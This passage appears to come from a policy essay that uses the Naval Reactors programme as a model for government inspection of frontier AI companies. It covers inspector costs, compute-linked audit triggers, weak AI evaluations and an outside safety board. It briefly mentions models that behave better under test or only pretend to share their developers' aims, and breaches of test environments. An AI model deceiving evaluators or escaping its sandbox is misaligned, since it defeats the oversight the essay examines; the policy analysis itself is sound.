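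The cost depends mainly on pay. Ordinary federal salary scales stop at roughly $200,000 a year, so an engineer might cost the government $400,000 with benefits and overheads. Anthropic's pay is much harder to match, because the company expects to record another $23.7 billion in expenses, over an average of about 2.1 years, for shares it has already promised to staff. Divided equally among employees, that would be about $2 million each per year on top of salary. The shares aren't divided equally and the expense isn't a cash payment, but the gap in pay is still very large.

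| Scenario | Engineers needed | Yearly cost at $400,000 each | Yearly cost at $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only half the workforce needs technical oversight | 166 | $66 million | $331 million |
| Naval ratio for the whole workforce | 331 | $133 million | $663 million |
| The company doubles in size | 663 | $265 million | $1.3 billion |

A levy on the companies could pay for even the $663 million, which is about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its 2026 rate. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for all of its projects, enough to pay for 331 engineers at the lower rate for about half a year.

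Even with enough money, the government couldn't offer inspectors the equity that makes jobs at the companies so attractive, because federal inspectors shouldn't own shares in the companies they inspect. It could offer high salaries, interesting work and access to the most advanced models. Some people would also accept less money because they think the work is important, as many employees of non-profit evaluators presumably do already.

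Training 331 inspectors would also take more than three years at the rate of Rickover's Oak Ridge course, which produced about 100 graduates a year. Anthropic grew more than fivefold in the 21 months after the end of 2024, when it had about 940 employees. If that growth continued, a government that aimed for today's ratio of inspectors to employees might never reach it.

The naval ratio is only a rough guide. The 300 engineers also reviewed reactors aboard ships, so the ratio for laboratory oversight alone was lower than one in 16. Anthropic's 5,300 employees include people in sales and other jobs that need little technical oversight. Both points suggest that the government would need fewer inspectors than the ratio implies. But the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it. If the number of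 inspectors needed depends on the amount of work rather than the number of employees, the ratio could greatly underestimate it.

The government could start by placing 30 or 40 good engineers at each leading company and concentrating them on the most dangerous work. This would be far below the naval ratio, but it would be more people than any evaluator had inside any of these companies in late 2026.

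### A technology that changes within months

Every two years, Naval Reactors' headquarters checked how safely crews ran each prototype reactor. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. On the naval schedule, AI inspectors would arrive after the company had replaced the model due for inspection, probably several times. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly and periodic in-depth review of what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture.

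The government could instead link inspections to the amount of computing used in training. Hastings-Woodhouse found that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required new tests whenever effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. A 16-fold increase would therefore trigger four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. She would also require reports at regular intervals and whenever a model showed a listed capability, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

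Inspectors of an AI project would be less sure what to look for than reactor inspectors are. A reactor inspector can compare temperatures, pressures and radiation doses with limits engineers have calculated, whereas AI tests are much less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results reveal much about behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, especially when several agents work together.

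AI models may behave better during a test than afterwards. Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognise when a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Reactor inspectors only have to watch for deception by people, which does sometimes happen, as the Charleston cheating showed. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, but they think the top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

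These difficulties would limit even excellent inspectors. An inspector can establish that a company ran its tests, kept its monitors switched on and investigated strange behaviour, but cannot yet certify that a new model is safe the way a Naval Reactors engineer could say that a prototype met its design limits.

### Reactor engineering or Los Alamos research?

How much of the naval system would suit an AI project depends partly on which kind of nuclear work AI development resembles. Much of it resembles running a reactor, since companies train, test and operate models for customers every day. They can write procedures for who may start a training run, which networks an agent may reach, and when someone must shut it down. The breaches of 2026 occurred partly because test environments weren't sealed when they should have been. Staff can check network connections before each test, as a reactor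 crew checks valves, and a resident inspector can confirm that they did.

Training a new model is more like research at Los Alamos. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so nobody can write a complete procedure for handling it. Strict compliance could even be dangerous, because AI staff could follow a mistaken test procedure, as the workers who packed the Los Alamos drum did. Researchers need the freedom to investigate odd results and to say when a procedure is wrong.

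Rickover supervised naval reactors closely while they were still experimental. This gives only limited support to the idea that close control also suits immature technology, because there is little detailed safety evidence from those years and his engineers understood the physics fairly well.

The two kinds of AI work probably need different rules. A project could apply naval discipline to computer security, access and the running of agents, where people know what correct work looks like. For training and research, it could let scientists choose their methods but require evidence of safety before they moved to a larger model or gave a model more freedom. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar checkpoints.

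The boundary between routine operation and experiment won't always be clear, because AI companies use their models to do research. When a model helps to design its successor, the same activity is both. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high.

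### Should the project have an outside safety board?

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider access to computer systems. Her board would be part of the project's leadership, whereas the Safety Board sits outside the Department of Energy and mostly advises it. An AI project could have either kind of board, or both.

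The best argument for an outside board is that the project would begin without the large staff of experienced federal inspectors that let Naval Reactors manage without one. An outside board could also question the director when the project was under pressure to beat another country. At Hanford, the Safety Board found a problem with safety culture that the department's own review had largely missed. Independent opinions are even more valuable in AI, where specialists disagree about which failures are likely.

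But few people are qualified to oversee this work, and a board would compete with the project's own inspectors for them. It could also blur responsibility if managers treated the board's approval as proof of safety. Each additional body with access to secret models gives spies another target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

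An AI board also couldn't copy the Safety Board's procedure unchanged, because it would be too slow. The Secretary of Energy has about four and a half months to answer a recommendation and deliver a plan. In that time, a company working at Anthropic's recent pace could finish training about three models.

The case for an outside board is stronger for AI than for naval reactors, because an AI project would have newer inspectors and a less predictable technology. On most matters, the board would need only to advise, if it had guaranteed access and the director had to respond to its advice in public within, say, two weeks. The board should probably have a veto over a few decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as giving a new model access to the internet. Congress gave the Safety Board a similar veto at Rocky Flats in 1991.
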